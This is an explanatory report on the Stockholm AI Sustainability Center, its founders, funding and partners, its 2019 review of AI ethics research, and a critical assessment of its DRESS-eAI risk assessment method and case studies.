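# Anna Felländer and the AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm

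## Who founded the AI Sustainability Center, and why?

The AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm helped companies and public agencies look for unintended harm their AI systems might cause, such as discrimination or intrusion on privacy. The economist Anna Felländer and Elaine Weidman Grunewald, a former executive of the telecom equipment maker Ericsson, founded it in 2018. It later became a software company, anch.AI. The Canadian firm Fairly AI then bought anch.AI, and the combined company took the name Asenion, according to *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, a notice from the investor Benhamou Global Ventures.

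### Felländer's route to the idea

Felländer was a macroeconomist before she worked on AI. According to her CV in Wallenius Wilhelmsen's *Recommendations by the nomination committee 2020* (2020), she spent nearly nine years in the Swedish government, at the Ministry of Finance and in the crisis secretariat of the Prime Minister's Office. In 2010 she moved to Swedbank, one of Sweden's largest banks, where she became chief economist before leaving in 2016. From 2017 to 2019 she advised the government on digitalisation and was affiliated with the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH).

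Her publications from those years are a better guide to the Center than her job titles. In 2016 she wrote for a government commission about the welfare that digitalisation creates "beyond GDP". A 2017 working paper dealt with consumer surplus in banking, the value customers get beyond what they pay. A customer who pays a bill by phone in a minute instead of queuing at a branch is better off, but the national accounts miss most of that gain. The same interest appears in Felländer's 2018 slides, *Frigör möjligheterna och stå beredd för utmaningarna i den nya AI eran*, which include mismeasurement as one of four possible explanations for the productivity paradox, the puzzle that new technology can spread widely while productivity figures hardly move.

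Felländer had spent years on benefits that the accounts leave out, and she argues that AI also causes harms they leave out. She more or less said this in an interview with Norstedts Juridik, a Swedish legal publisher, where she described the harm as "negative hidden values".

### Why she calls it pollution

A negative externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. When a factory pollutes a river, for example, the price its customers pay doesn't cover the damage downstream. Because the factory doesn't pay for the damage either, it produces more and uses dirtier methods than it otherwise would, even if nobody intends any harm.

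Felländer applied this to AI. According to her company biography, The Org's *Anna Felländer*, she concluded in 2016 that AI was becoming a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, and that it was producing "a new type of digital pollution". The firm that runs an algorithm gains sales or saves labour, but its accounts don't record the harm to other people. A biased model might deny someone a loan, or a system might nudge people into choices they would not otherwise have made, which is what she means by lost autonomy.

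Before the Center existed, Felländer described algorithms in separate parts of a company, each aimed at profit or productivity, with nobody overseeing the ethical choices they make (*AI Sustainability*, January 2018). In one of her examples, an insurer keeps sending advertisements for child insurance to a woman who has had a miscarriage, though no one at the company chose to do so.

When companies cause ordinary pollution, consumers get angry and regulators impose sanctions. Felländer thought that both pressures were missing for AI. Regulators had trouble understanding the technology well enough to apply rules to it, and the rules lagged anyway. In an interview for *New Global Hub Helps Companies Avoid the Ethical Pitfalls of AI* (Brown, 2019), Weidman Grunewald likewise said that the GDPR, the EU's new data protection law, was a starting point, but "the regulatory frameworks can't keep up".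 Customers could not see how companies used their data, and even those who could often had nowhere else to go. Felländer told Norstedts Juridik that when Facebook makes a mistake, the consumer has no alternative. Organisations would therefore have to find the harm themselves before anyone forced them to.

Her view of customers had changed by then. In the January 2018 essay she described data as a currency that people exchange for better services in a "hidden trade agreement", and she expected them to withdraw it from companies that could not account for their ethics. With less data, those companies' algorithms would get worse and they would lose out. This is the reasoning behind the "trust premium" that Weidman Grunewald promised on the website of Telia, the Nordic telecom operator. But a trust premium depends on customers being able to tell careful companies from careless ones and leave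 the careless ones. If they can do neither, as in the pollution argument, a careful company earns little from its care, and the main reason left to be careful is fear of the law.

### How far the comparison goes

Others besides Felländer have compared digital harms to pollution. In *Data Pollution*, published in July of the year the center was founded, the legal scholar Ben Shahar (2018) treated the theft of 143 million people's financial records from the credit bureau Equifax as a "data emission problem". Washington Monthly has also compared the by-products of the commercial internet to the industrial waste of the nineteenth century.

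Strictly, some of what she calls an externality is a problem of unequal information. A customer who accepts a platform's terms is a party to the deal, and if that customer is harmed because the terms were impossible to understand, the usual remedy is disclosure or a ban on the worst terms. Another example in her January 2018 essay looks more like a textbook externality. American courts used software to predict reoffending, and the software was biased against black defendants, who had never agreed to anything with its maker. The term "digital pollution" covers both situations, although they need different remedies.

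Measurement is the bigger difficulty. A sensor in a chimney can measure its emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide from one plant is the same as a tonne from another, so governments can tax emissions, cap them or let firms trade permits. Discrimination has no common unit. One can compare how often a credit model wrongly refuses women and men, but this takes data on sex and on who would have repaid, which a lender may not have, and somebody still has to decide which kind of error counts as unfair. Lost autonomy is even harder to measure, because one would need to know what a person would have chosen without the nudge.

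Economists and lawyers are still trying to price such things. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) propose a Pigouvian tax, one set to match the harm done to others, on digital services that capture attention. Attention can at least be measured crudely in minutes of use, although an hour of a language course would then be taxed the same as an hour of outrage. Elsewhere, regulators are still naming the harm. In *Collective societal risks*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) calls on the EU to recognise the collective societal risks of AI as a category in its trade rules.

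The comparison with pollution explains well why a firm might neglect these harms, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do about them. There is no meter for these harms, so someone has to ask the people who build and run a system what could go wrong with it. The Center did this with a questionnaire-based method that it later named DRESS-eAI.

### Two founders

Elaine Weidman Grunewald and Anna Felländer founded the AI Sustainability Center in 2018, according to *Sustainable AI*, the Center's own survey of research (Larsson, Anneroth and colleagues, 2019). Brown and Telia, also writing in the Center's first years, call both women co-founders, and Felländer's 2020 CV lists her as "Co-founder and CEO".

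Many later biographies name only Felländer as founder. Epicenter's *AI Sustainability Center*, a profile from August 2021, does this, as do tbtech's *Creating sustainable, trustworthy AI*, an account of a talk she gave that year, and her speaker's biography at the Data Innovation Summit. The Org says she founded anch.AI itself in 2018, treating the Center and the company it later became as one. None of them explains why it omits Weidman Grunewald. The sources closest to the event, one of them published by the Center, name two founders and should carry more weight here.

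Weidman Grunewald brought experience of running sustainability work inside a large company. She had spent 20 years at Ericsson, according to Sustainable Brands' *Elaine Weidman-Grunewald*, and rose to senior vice president and chief sustainability and public affairs officer, with a seat on the executive team. There she developed a concept called Technology for Good and built partnerships around it, according to Women in Tech's *Elaine Weidman Grünewald*. She also headed the company's humanitarian and disaster response programme, according to her biography in WPDI's *Elaine Weidman Grunewald*. Felländer's January 2018 essay had predicted that an "AI Sustainability Strategy" would be the new form of corporate social responsibility. Weidman Grunewald had already worked in corporate social responsibility and knew how a board comes to take responsibility for a company's effects on outsiders. Two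 of the six people who wrote the 2019 survey also worked at Ericsson Research, although Ericsson is missing from the partner lists below.

### What "Sustainable AI" meant

The Center called its approach Sustainable AI. Larsson and colleagues define it as one in which AI's good and bad effects on people and society "are as important as the commercial benefits or efficiency gains". This is broader than what Felländer had written a year earlier. In the January 2018 essay, sustainability was a company's long-term commitment to its customers to be transparent, accountable and consistent with its own ethical principles. The later definition also covers people who are not customers, as an argument about externalities must. But it doesn't specify how to weigh harm against savings, for example how much money a hospital's triage system would have to save to justify slightly worse care for one group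 of patients.

In AI, "sustainability" has since come to mean something different from what Felländer meant by it. In *Sustainable AI*, van Wynsberghe (2021) defined the term by ecological integrity and social justice across the whole life of an AI product. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, focuses on AI and the environment. Readers today will probably think of electricity and water, which were not the Center's subject.

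The Center aimed to develop frameworks that organisations could use to find and deal with ethical pitfalls, to do research across disciplines, and to advise companies, start-ups and regulators. It eventually wanted to create a standard or certificate for the ethical management of AI. Weidman Grunewald told Brown that there was "nothing really out there" to guide companies on the sustainability side of new technology. That was a slight overstatement, since IBM had released a toolkit the previous autumn that scanned models for bias, and the large American technology companies had been discussing best practice in the Partnership on AI since 2016. But IBM's toolkit was for engineers, and she wanted a risk assessment that a whole organisation could use to decide what to do with AI.

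### Partners

The published lists of partners differ, mostly because they record different roles. Telecom Drive's *Telia Company Establishes AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm*, a trade-press copy of Telia's announcement, covers the launch. KTH's *AI Sustainability Center (AISC)* covers the research project that Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded between 2018 and 2021. Altinget's *AI Sustainability Center and Arbetsförmedlingen announce partnership to ensure a sustainable approach* covers a separate agreement with Arbetsförmedlingen, the public employment service.

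| Role | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Founding partners at the launch | Telia; Microsoft; the technology investor Atomico; the media company Bonnier |
| Also involved at the launch | KTH; the Swedish tax agency |
| Members of the Vinnova project: companies | Telia; Google Sweden; the law firm Cirio; the AI company Sana Labs; the venture capital firm Creandum; the analysis firm Whispr Group |
| Members of the Vinnova project: public bodies and universities | The municipalities of Stockholm and Malmö; Karolinska Institutet; the universities of Linköping, Lund and Umeå |
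| Three-year partnership on AI in job matching | Arbetsförmedlingen |

Telia is the only founding partner that was also a member of the project. Felländer's 2020 CV lists roles at two other members, as an adviser to Sana Labs and a board member of Whispr Group. The Center said it brought together companies, universities, public agencies and civil society, but the table contains no consumer association, trade union or civil rights group.

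### Who paid

Vinnova funded the project in stages, under a programme for what it calls challenge-driven innovation. The first grant, recorded in Vinnova's *AI Ethics and Sustainability*, was SEK 480,000 for April 2018 to January 2019, and it went to Felländer's own company, Anna Felländer AB. It paid for a review of research and a first version of the framework, and the project's members describe the Center as one of the results. That version was based on four pitfalls: misuse of data and AI, the bias of the creator, immature AI, and data bias. All four had appeared in Felländer's essay three months before the grant began, the last as "machine bias", so they did not originate in the funded review, though it may have tested or refined them.

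The main grant was about twenty times larger. Vinnova's *Framework for Sustainable AI* records SEK 10 million for May 2019 to May 2021, with AI Sustainability Center Stockholm AB as coordinator. A further SEK 25,000, recorded in Vinnova's *Nordic Innovation Summit*, supported Weidman Grunewald's appearance on a panel in Seattle. The center was a Swedish limited company (AB), though its name may suggest a university institute. Universities took part in the project, but the company developed the framework. Public money therefore helped build something a company could later sell. This was consistent with Vinnova's programme, since one stated aim of the project was to strengthen Swedish competitiveness.

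### Partners as test cases

The organisations whose AI the Center set out to assess were also its partners. This made sense because partners could give the Center real systems on which to try its new method. They could also show it what data went into a model and what targets the model was built to meet, which outsiders can rarely see.

When Telia joined, it was selling Crowd Insights, a product that uses anonymised data on people's movements to help cities plan transport. Kristofer Ågren, who was head of data insights in the Telia division concerned, told Brown that the product was a reason to work on risk early. Telia said that it put privacy first by grouping the data, while Brown pointed to a number of studies on the privacy risks of compiling such data. In the terms of Felländer's own argument, the polluters had joined the body that was to assess the pollution. The phone users exposed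 to the privacy risks were not members, and neither were the jobseekers whom Arbetsförmedlingen's matching systems would sort.

This gave the Center a reason to prefer findings that a partner could fix cheaply over a finding that the partner should drop a product, though it does not make the assessments wrong. The Center also applied its method only to organisations already worried enough to join. The project's members reported to Vinnova that they had tested the framework on about 70% of the partners, who had "thus avoided pitfalls" and built competitive business models. They did not say how many pitfalls they had found or compare the partners with organisations that had not used the framework, and Vinnova notes that its editors did not look at the text.

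## What did the Center's research say about the harms of AI?

The Center's main piece of research was a 44-page inventory of existing knowledge about the ethical, social and legal problems of AI, published on 9 April 2019. Larsson and colleagues reviewed reports and studies, counted citations, and looked more closely at health care, telecom and digital platforms. They ran no experiments and assessed no company's system. Most of the AI they wrote about sorts, ranks or predicts, such as systems that choose which advertisement to show or score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The inventory doesn't cover programs that write essays or draw pictures on request, which is what many people now mean by AI.

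### Four problems

The review covers bias, accountability, malicious use, and transparency together with explainability. The evidence is best for bias, because researchers can test for it. In one test, three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women and far fewer with lighter-skinned men. ImageNet, a database of about 14 million labelled pictures, came largely from a few countries such as the US and the UK, and Indian wedding dresses were classified as "performance art" or "costumes".

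AI can cause these harms without anyone intending them. Amazon developed a tool to rank job applicants that learned from its training material to prefer men and mark down applications from universities with many women. Larsson and colleagues also describe a proposed solution from Pymetrics, a New York company. An employer's best staff play games that measure traits such as memory and appetite for risk, and the software then recommends applicants with similar traits, without using their name, sex or age. Larsson and colleagues say only that this method probably has problems of its own. One possible problem is that if a firm has mostly promoted men, its "best staff" are mostly men, and the games may lead the software to keep favoring men.

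The inventory raises more questions about accountability than it answers. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman in Arizona, and the blame could lie with the software, the safety driver, the hardware or events on the road. This uncertainty matters for Felländer's comparison with pollution, since making the polluter pay requires knowing who the polluter is. The inventory includes a proposal to treat such systems like medicines and watch for side effects in live tests.

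Malicious use covers automated hacking, remote control of cars to attack people, and networks of fake accounts that try to sway elections. This category fits awkwardly with the Center's focus on unintended harm. In the same chapter, Larsson and colleagues described how outsiders can test a system for unintended bias by sending it requests from invented users who differ only in, say, sex or age. They warned that American companies could block such tests with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

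### Why openness is hard

The most original part of the review is its list of seven obstacles to transparency. The lead author, Stefan Larsson, a legal scholar at Lund University who also advised the Center, wrote the list. He explains the obstacles more fully in a companion report from the Center, *The Socio-Legal Relevance of Artificial Intelligence* (Larsson, 2019).

| Obstacle | How it gets in the way |
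|---|---|
| Ownership | Companies keep software and data secret to stay ahead of competitors |
| Gaming | People who know how a system works can manipulate it |
| Literacy | Most people lack the expertise to judge an algorithm, and regulators struggle too |
| Language | The metaphors in an explanation affect what people understand and accept |
| Data markets | Data passes between so many brokers and trackers that it is hard to follow |
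| Personalised results | Each person sees only their own prices or advertisements, so patterns across a population stay hidden |
| Complexity | A model can solve a problem without anyone being able to say exactly how |

Full openness can defeat its own purpose because it helps people game the system. Twitter's list of trending topics was supposed to show what people were talking about, but Larsson notes that even slight disclosure of how Twitter chose the topics let manipulators flood some of them with automated accounts. Similarly, if an insurer announced that it checks every claim above a certain sum for fraud, dishonest customers would claim slightly less.

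One way round this is auditability, the inventory's term for having an independent examiner study how the system performs without making the formula public. That would deal with gaming and, if the examiner keeps the company's secrets, with ownership too. It would help less with the other obstacles. For example, a woman who sees an advertisement for a badly paid job can't tell that men are seeing better ones, and reading the source code wouldn't help her. Somebody has to collect the advertisements that many people see and compare them. Larsson's list gives good reasons to think that disclosure to customers, the usual remedy for unequal information, would achieve little here.

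### Counting the literature

For the second part of the inventory, Fredrik Åström, a Lund specialist in bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications), searched the Web of Science, a database of mostly international journals, in November 2018. He looked for articles with terms from each of two lists in their title, abstract or keywords. The first had 13 technical terms, such as "machine learning", "robotics" and "big data". The second had nine, including "accountability", "social bias", and any word beginning with "ethic", "moral" or "legal".

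The search found 2,706 publications, three quarters of them from after 2011, with 141,083 references in total. Åström then mapped the 731 journals that these publications cited at least ten times, placing two journals close together if the same articles often cited both. The map showed five clusters: law, psychology, computer science, medicine and the social sciences. *Science* and *Nature*, the most cited journals, were in the middle of the map and belonged to no cluster.

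A second map showed which of 306 terms, each appearing at least 20 times, occurred together. "Ethics" and "morality" sat near "robotics" and "autonomous systems", while "machine learning" and "algorithm" were elsewhere, among technical terms. A third group contained terms about privacy and medical research. This suggests that in 2018 scholars who wrote about ethics more often had robots in mind than the statistical models already used to rank job applicants.

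Larsson and colleagues put more weight on another result, that "accountability" and "social bias" appeared less often than "ethics". But all three were search terms, so the design of the search affected how often each appeared. It matched "ethic" with any ending, including "ethics", "ethical" and "ethicist", but matched "social bias" only as an exact phrase. "Fairness", "discrimination" and "transparency" were not search terms. The search would therefore have missed a study of discrimination in hiring software that used none of the nine terms, but included a paper on surgical robotics whose abstract mentions an ethics committee. Papers like the latter may partly explain why the medical cluster was so large.

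Counting citations can show which fields draw on the same journals and how fast a literature is growing, but not how common a harm is or whether the cited articles are right. Growth is also hard to interpret here because the inventory doesn't give the total number of AI articles. Research on AI was growing too, so the share that dealt with ethics could have been falling. The authors also say that much of the thinking was appearing in reports and white papers, which a search of journals mostly misses.

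### "Sustainable" without the environment

Neither list of search terms includes the word "sustainable" or any term for energy, climate or waste. In the inventory, "sustainable" means socially sustainable, and the literature on "sustainable AI" is the literature on AI and ethics.

In *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023) object to loose use of the term "sustainable". They write about AI in general and don't mention the Center. They want anyone who calls a system sustainable to apply four tests, checking whether its purpose and its production are each good for the environment and for society. A system that passes only some of the tests has "thin" sustainability. They would reserve the label for systems with "thick" sustainability, which pass every test that applies. They worry that companies and governments benefit from the word, and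 so can use a partial success as cover for an otherwise harmful practice.

By this standard the Center's work could establish thin sustainability at best. A hiring tool could treat men and women equally and still run on electricity from coal. In the Center's defence, it defined what it meant by the word, and it was describing a way of managing AI, not judging a product. Others also give the word a social meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe (2025) count discrimination from biased training data, along with carbon emissions, as one way in which AI is unsustainable. Heilinger and colleagues think that no AI technology should yet qualify as sustainable, so the strict standard can't help a buyer choose between two systems.

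Still, there is a real risk of misunderstanding, especially because the Center hoped to issue certificates. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* includes AI's material, carbon and water footprint in its discussion of risks. A customer could reasonably expect a certificate for sustainable AI to cover that footprint.

### Health care, telecom and platforms

The best worked example in the third part is Natural Cycles, a contraceptive app. A woman records her temperature regularly, and the app uses the changes to estimate how likely she is to become pregnant. The Swedish Medical Products Agency, which oversees such apps as medical devices, investigated after hundreds of complaints about unwanted pregnancies. It closed the case once the instructions made the risk clearer.

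Larsson and colleagues point out that this left more of the responsibility with the user, who could have an unintended pregnancy if she can't understand the instructions. This is an example of the literacy obstacle Larsson describes. The example is weaker as evidence that the algorithm was faulty. Every contraceptive fails for some users, and the inventory doesn't include the number of women using the app or the failure rate they should have expected, so the hundreds of complaints could be due to a bad product or just a large number of users.

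Another example is a program that estimates how long patients will live once cancer has spread to their bones. It is meant to help doctors avoid overtreating or undertreating them, and its makers had validated it on different populations. Even if the estimate is accurate on average, a doctor still has to explain to an individual patient why it is a reason against a treatment.

The telecom study is less critical. It describes how operators, which together have 5.7 billion mobile subscribers, use AI to predict traffic and repair faults without human help. It also raises a fair question about who is responsible when a hospital's AI depends on a network that also runs on AI. But it gives no example of a person being harmed, and it omits the sale of movement data, as in Telia's Crowd Insights. Two of its authors were from Ericsson, which may or may not have influenced these omissions.

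With digital platforms, the difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. A platform that automatically removes offensive posts needs a rule for what is offensive, but its users live in many countries and disagree about that. Larsson and colleagues ask whether software should passively reproduce a society's prejudices or work against them, and who gets to decide.

Larsson develops this idea in the companion report, calling it the "mirror effect". A system that learns from human behaviour reflects the society it learned from, including its discrimination. Pictures that mostly show women in kitchens might describe an unequal society correctly, but software trained on them then influences that society. Its developers therefore can't be neutral, because leaving the data alone is as much a choice as correcting it. The mirror metaphor slightly understates the problem, since in one study that Larsson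 cites, the system exaggerated the bias in its pictures. Larsson adds that such a system can also be useful, because it can expose prejudice in an organisation's past decisions.

Both founders signed the preface to this report, and Larsson published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Droit et Société* in December 2019. The Center may have published other reports. Members of its follow-up project told Vinnova that their published reports, seminars and debates had "far exceeded expectations", but they gave no titles.

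### The three recommendations

Larsson and colleagues first call for a more focused approach to regulation, including better-educated regulators. Their cases show real uncertainty about who answers for a failure, but not that Sweden lacked rules or that its regulators were idle. In 2017 the government had made it easier to test self-driving cars, while still requiring a human driver, and the Medical Products Agency did investigate the app. In a companion report, Larsson argues more sharply that laws on discrimination, marketing and data protection already applied to AI, and that the hard part was discovering when a system broke them. This supports giving regulators better methods of detection more than it supports new laws. Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, then examined guidelines as a softer alternative, with a focus on the EU.

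The second recommendation is for interdisciplinary research. The wedding dress example supports it well, since engineers can build an accurate classifier without noticing that its categories are American. The citation map is weaker evidence, because one would expect separate clusters of journals in any large literature, and the authors only presumed that people work in the fields they cite. They also had a stake in the recommendation, since three months before the inventory appeared, the project's members had told Vinnova that the Center contained "a multidisciplinary academic hub".

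The third, on trust, has the least evidence behind it. Larsson and colleagues call trust essential to getting value from AI, and recommend more study of how it relates to bias, transparency and accountability. This is worth studying, but they offer no measurements of how far people trust AI or what changes their minds. They assert, for instance, that fatal crashes will damage acceptance of self-driving cars even if the cars are safer than human drivers. That is plausible, but it also shows that trust doesn't depend only on safety, so a company could win trust without making anything safer.

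None of the three covers what a company should do about a system it already runs. Larsson's companion report concludes that "principles without processes are ineffectual". Larsson later helped Felländer, Rebane and colleagues write up such a process in *Achieving a Data‐Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*.

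## How does the Center's risk assessment method work, and has it been shown to work?

DRESS-eAI, the Center's method, takes an organisation through six phases to find out how one of its AI systems could harm people and what to do about it. Organisations have used it on real systems and made changes as a result, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm.

Felländer and colleagues give the fullest description of the method in a paper released as a preprint in 2021 and published in *Digital Society* in August 2022. They modelled the method's phases on ISO 31000:2009, an international standard for risk management, so that a company's risk department would recognise the procedure. Each assessment covers one use case, meaning one AI system and the purpose it serves. Most of the information comes from staff answering questions about the system. The method doesn't directly measure bias in the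 model or its training data.

### Risks, pitfalls and fundamentals

Felländer and colleagues list eight risks, each tied to a right.

| Risk | Right | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy intrusion | Privacy | Using personal data without regard to consent, the law or people's interests |
| Amplified discrimination | Fair treatment | Causing, maintaining or increasing prejudice against protected groups |
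| Violation of autonomy | Autonomy | Manipulating people's decisions without their consent |
| Social exclusion and segregation | Inclusion | Unfairly denying people resources, rights or a part in normal social life |
| Harm to safety | Physical safety | Physical harm from underdeveloped AI, through an organisation's negligence |
| Harm to security of information | Security of information | Damage from unauthorised access to private data |
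| Misinformation and disinformation | Being informed | Spreading information regarded as false and harmful to society |
| Prevention of access to public service | Access to public services | Denying people social assistance or other public services |

In the preprint, Felländer and colleagues counted only information that had "universally been declared as false", a condition almost nothing would meet. The journal version is more workable but leaves open who decides what is false.

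The four pitfalls are the root causes of these harms. Misuse or overuse of data covers systems that are intrusive or used for purposes their makers didn't intend. Bias of the creator means that developers build in their own values, knowingly or not, or don't understand how the system will behave on a larger scale. Immature data and AI means too little training, or training on unrepresentative data. Data bias means that the data don't match reality "or the preferred reality". Accurate records of a discriminatory labour market can therefore count as biased, and the organisation has to decide which reality it prefers.

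The pitfalls overlap. For example, a data set with too few women could count as either immature data or data bias. Felländer and colleagues accept this, and assign each question to the pitfall that best fits the stage of the system's life that the question is about.

The four fundamentals are safeguards that every organisation needs. Accountability means that it answers for its decisions, and governance means that it has policies and keeps checking whether people follow them. A bank, for example, has transparency if it can trace a refused loan back through its model and find what went wrong, but it has explainability only if the applicant can also understand the reason in ordinary language.

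### Where the lists came from

The eight risks came from the 2019 inventory and later expert reviews, and their definitions draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the pitfalls and fundamentals, the Center held round tables, panels and seminars with 18 organisations over several years from 2018. The journal version has a table of the experts' roles that is missing from the preprint. The table adds up to 103 people if nobody is counted twice. They include ten machine learning researchers, ten practising lawyers and 11 company board representatives. Human Rights Watch and Civil Rights Defenders took part, which partly fills a gap in the Center's partner lists, but no trade union or consumer association did.

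Felländer and colleagues analysed notes from these meetings and report that the experts "reached a consensus" on the four pitfalls. But Felländer had already listed all four in her January 2018 essay, so the experts can't have discovered them. If they started from her list, they were also less likely to come up with a fifth. The "independent" expert groups that later commented on the notes came from the same 18 organisations, several of which were the Center's partners.

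The Center also issued a Declaration of Ethical AI. Felländer described it to Epicenter as a set of human values for a data-driven world, including rights to privacy, fairness, equality and inclusion, autonomy, security and information. These largely match the rights in the table. According to Felländer and colleagues, an organisation can fulfil the Declaration by using DRESS-eAI to put the fundamentals in place and overcome the pitfalls. They name the Center as the Declaration's issuer in the preprint, but in the text of the journal version they call it only "a recent Declaration". A reader of the journal version could easily mistake it for an outside standard, but the Center produced both the Declaration and the method for fulfilling it.

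### The six phases

Phase A is scoping. Staff describe the use case in workshops and fill in three surveys about the organisation, its readiness for ethically risky AI, and the system being assessed.

Phase B is the risk scan, a questionnaire of over 150 questions that staff answer with "yes", "in progress", "not sure" or "no". They answer in eight roles: technical, legal, risk, compliance, communications, sustainability, human resources and business owner (someone from the part of the organisation that uses the system). The Center labels each question with one pitfall, one fundamental and one role. For example, technical staff have to say whether they have tested the model's results for fairness to different groups, perhaps by comparing error rates. This question is labelled data bias, governance and technical. A "no" points to exposure to data bias and to weak governance, but a "yes" shows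 only that somebody ran a test, which the model may have failed.

The Center can use the same answers for a gap analysis, which matches each of an organisation's stated principles to the relevant questions and compares it with what staff report. If a company has promised fairness but its technical staff answer "no" to the question about testing, the company has no testing to support its promise. This may be the most useful part of the scan, since the managers who sign a set of principles often don't know what the engineers do. Still, the analysis relies on the organisation's own account of both its principles and its practices.

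In phase C, staff from different roles use the results to write risk scenarios, each describing one way the system could cause harm. They judge how likely and how severe each scenario is and place it on a heat map, a grid that shows which scenarios are worst. In phase D, they choose remedies and put a named person in charge of each risk. Remedies can be technical, such as replacing personal records with synthetic data, or organisational, such as training staff or setting up an ethics board.

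Phase E is stakeholder engagement, in which the organisation asks outsiders for their views. The preprint focused this phase on people affected by the organisation's activities, but the journal version narrows it to people affected by the remedies. In both versions, outsiders are consulted after staff have decided which harms matter. That is a strange order for a method meant to find harm to outsiders, because a job seeker might know of a problem that nobody in the eight roles would think of. Felländer and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful involvement is hard to achieve, and their free online version doesn't support the whole phase.

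Phase F is a review. The organisation repeats the scan to see whether the remedies worked, and gives its opinion of the method.

### How far 150 questions go

Four pitfalls and four fundamentals make 16 combinations, so 150 questions provide about nine for each. Dividing the questions among eight roles as well makes 128 combinations, with about one question for each. The result for lawyers on accountability for immature AI, for example, would then depend on a single answer, and misreading one question could change it.

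The questions are actually spread less evenly than that. At least three of the published ones share the labels data bias, governance and technical, so some other combinations may have no question. This limits the precision of the results, though it isn't always a fault, since human resources staff probably can't say much about tracing a model's decisions. An organisation learns something if most answers about accountability are "no", but the result for one role in one combination means very little.

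Staff misread some questions. In an early version, the Center asked technical staff whether they had an automated process for validating data. It wanted to find automation without human oversight, which is a weakness, but a respondent would naturally assume that "yes" was the good answer. The Center added "with human oversight" to the question. It also reworded a question on whether the data represented "the reality you are trying to reflect", so that staff now compare the data with the population on which they will use the system, and dropped a question about diversity policy that duplicated another.

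These improvements came from using the method, but they make old answers hard to compare with new ones. That is a problem for the Center's database of results, which is meant partly for comparing organisations within and across sectors.

### Profiling job seekers

Felländer and colleagues report two case studies. In one, an organisation was developing a system to estimate how far each job seeker was from the labour market. They don't name the organisation, but it was probably Arbetsförmedlingen, the Center's partner on job matching. A deep learning model used 64 features, drawn from data such as work history, education, language skills and the state of the labour market. Fixed rules then put each person into one of three categories. From early on, there was concern that the system would discriminate against groups such as foreign-born women.

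A case worker could change the category. In the preprint, Felländer and colleagues added that this power depended on the outcome of the profiling and automatic sorting, so it apparently didn't apply equally to everyone. They left this out of the journal version, which makes the human check look stronger than it may have been.

The assessment found exposure mainly to bias of the creator and data bias, along with weak accountability and governance. Nine risk scenarios were both likely and severe. The organisation then redesigned the case workers' screen to keep them from misusing the results, wrote statements of the system's purpose, introduced ways to explain its outputs, and set up a permanent group on ethical AI. According to Felländer and colleagues, the system "could then be scaled".

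The main problems were bias in the data and among the developers, but the listed fixes deal mostly with misuse and explanation. None of them changes the training data, and Felländer and colleagues give no error rates for foreign-born women before or after the fixes. They mention that the organisation needed an approach to fairness for its future AI systems. The known result is that the organisation could extend the system to more people, but there is no published evidence that it had become fairer to the group that prompted the concern.

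### Detecting tax fraud

The other system was still an idea, so the organisation had a chance to find problems before spending much money. The system was meant to pick out transactions on online marketplaces for tax fraud checks, using information about the person and the transaction, and would have run inside the marketplaces' own computer systems.

Most of the assessment's findings concerned the organisation itself, which had no clear strategy for ethical AI, no systematic way to detect risks, nobody accountable for them and no ability to monitor AI systems. A year later, it had a policy on ethical AI and a plan for a steering committee. That is a modest result, and Felländer and colleagues don't report whether anyone built the system or whether the policy changed its design.

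The scan showed large exposure to data bias and bias of the creator, the same two pitfalls as in the other case. These may be the main dangers when an organisation classifies people, or the questionnaire may tend to produce this result whatever the system, and two cases are too few to tell which.

### How good the evidence is

There is a fair case for the method. Felländer and colleagues point out that few proposals for ethical AI had been tried on real organisations with real data, and they tried theirs on two. Asking people in several roles can reveal that nobody is responsible for a system, or that case workers don't know how to use its results, which a program that measures bias can't discover. The Center also learned from the job seeker case to question people on the business side, where many of the risks arose, so it added the role of business owner.

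Felländer and colleagues write that the cases "demonstrate the effectiveness and feasibility" of the method. The cases do show that it is feasible, but without a comparison group, they can't show what would have happened if the method hadn't been used. An organisation already worried about discrimination might have redesigned its screens and set up an ethics group anyway. Phase F calls for a repeat scan to track progress, but neither case study includes before-and-after results.

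The answers are also self-reported, and staff have a reason to make their own work look good. Each question is assigned to one role, so there is normally no second answer to check it against. In a section on the method's limits, added in the journal version, Felländer and colleagues recommend having several people answer the same questions or having someone independent review the answers. They report no results from either. A more demanding test would be to have outside engineers examine the same systems and compare the problems they find with those the scan found.

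They also warn that the method is prone to closed feedback loops, which could "erroneously verify its own effectiveness". If staff at many organisations overstated how carefully they test for bias, the Center's database would show data bias as a minor problem, and anyone using it to check or revise the questionnaire would see no reason to look harder. As a safeguard, the Center collects comments from the organisations it assesses. These help to find confusing questions, but the commenters may have the same blind spots as the people who answered.

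All five authors list the Center, or anch.AI as it had become by the journal version, as an affiliation on the first page, where readers can at least see it. They nevertheless declared that they had no competing interests, which is hard to accept in an evaluation of the company's own method. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the participating organisations have privacy rights over the case study data and the data are private.

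### The project's own account

In their summary for Vinnova, the project's members mention tests on about 70% of the partners. Lund University's research database links the paper by Felländer and colleagues to the same project, but the paper covers only the two cases above.

According to the summary, parts of the framework also served as input to the EU's high-level expert group on trustworthy AI, but the summary doesn't name a document. The group's best-known work, its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, dates from April 2019 (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*), a month before the Vinnova project began. The group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a questionnaire for organisations, fits better because it was first released in June 2019 and last updated in July 2020, both within the project's dates (Xia, Lu and colleagues,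 2023, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*).
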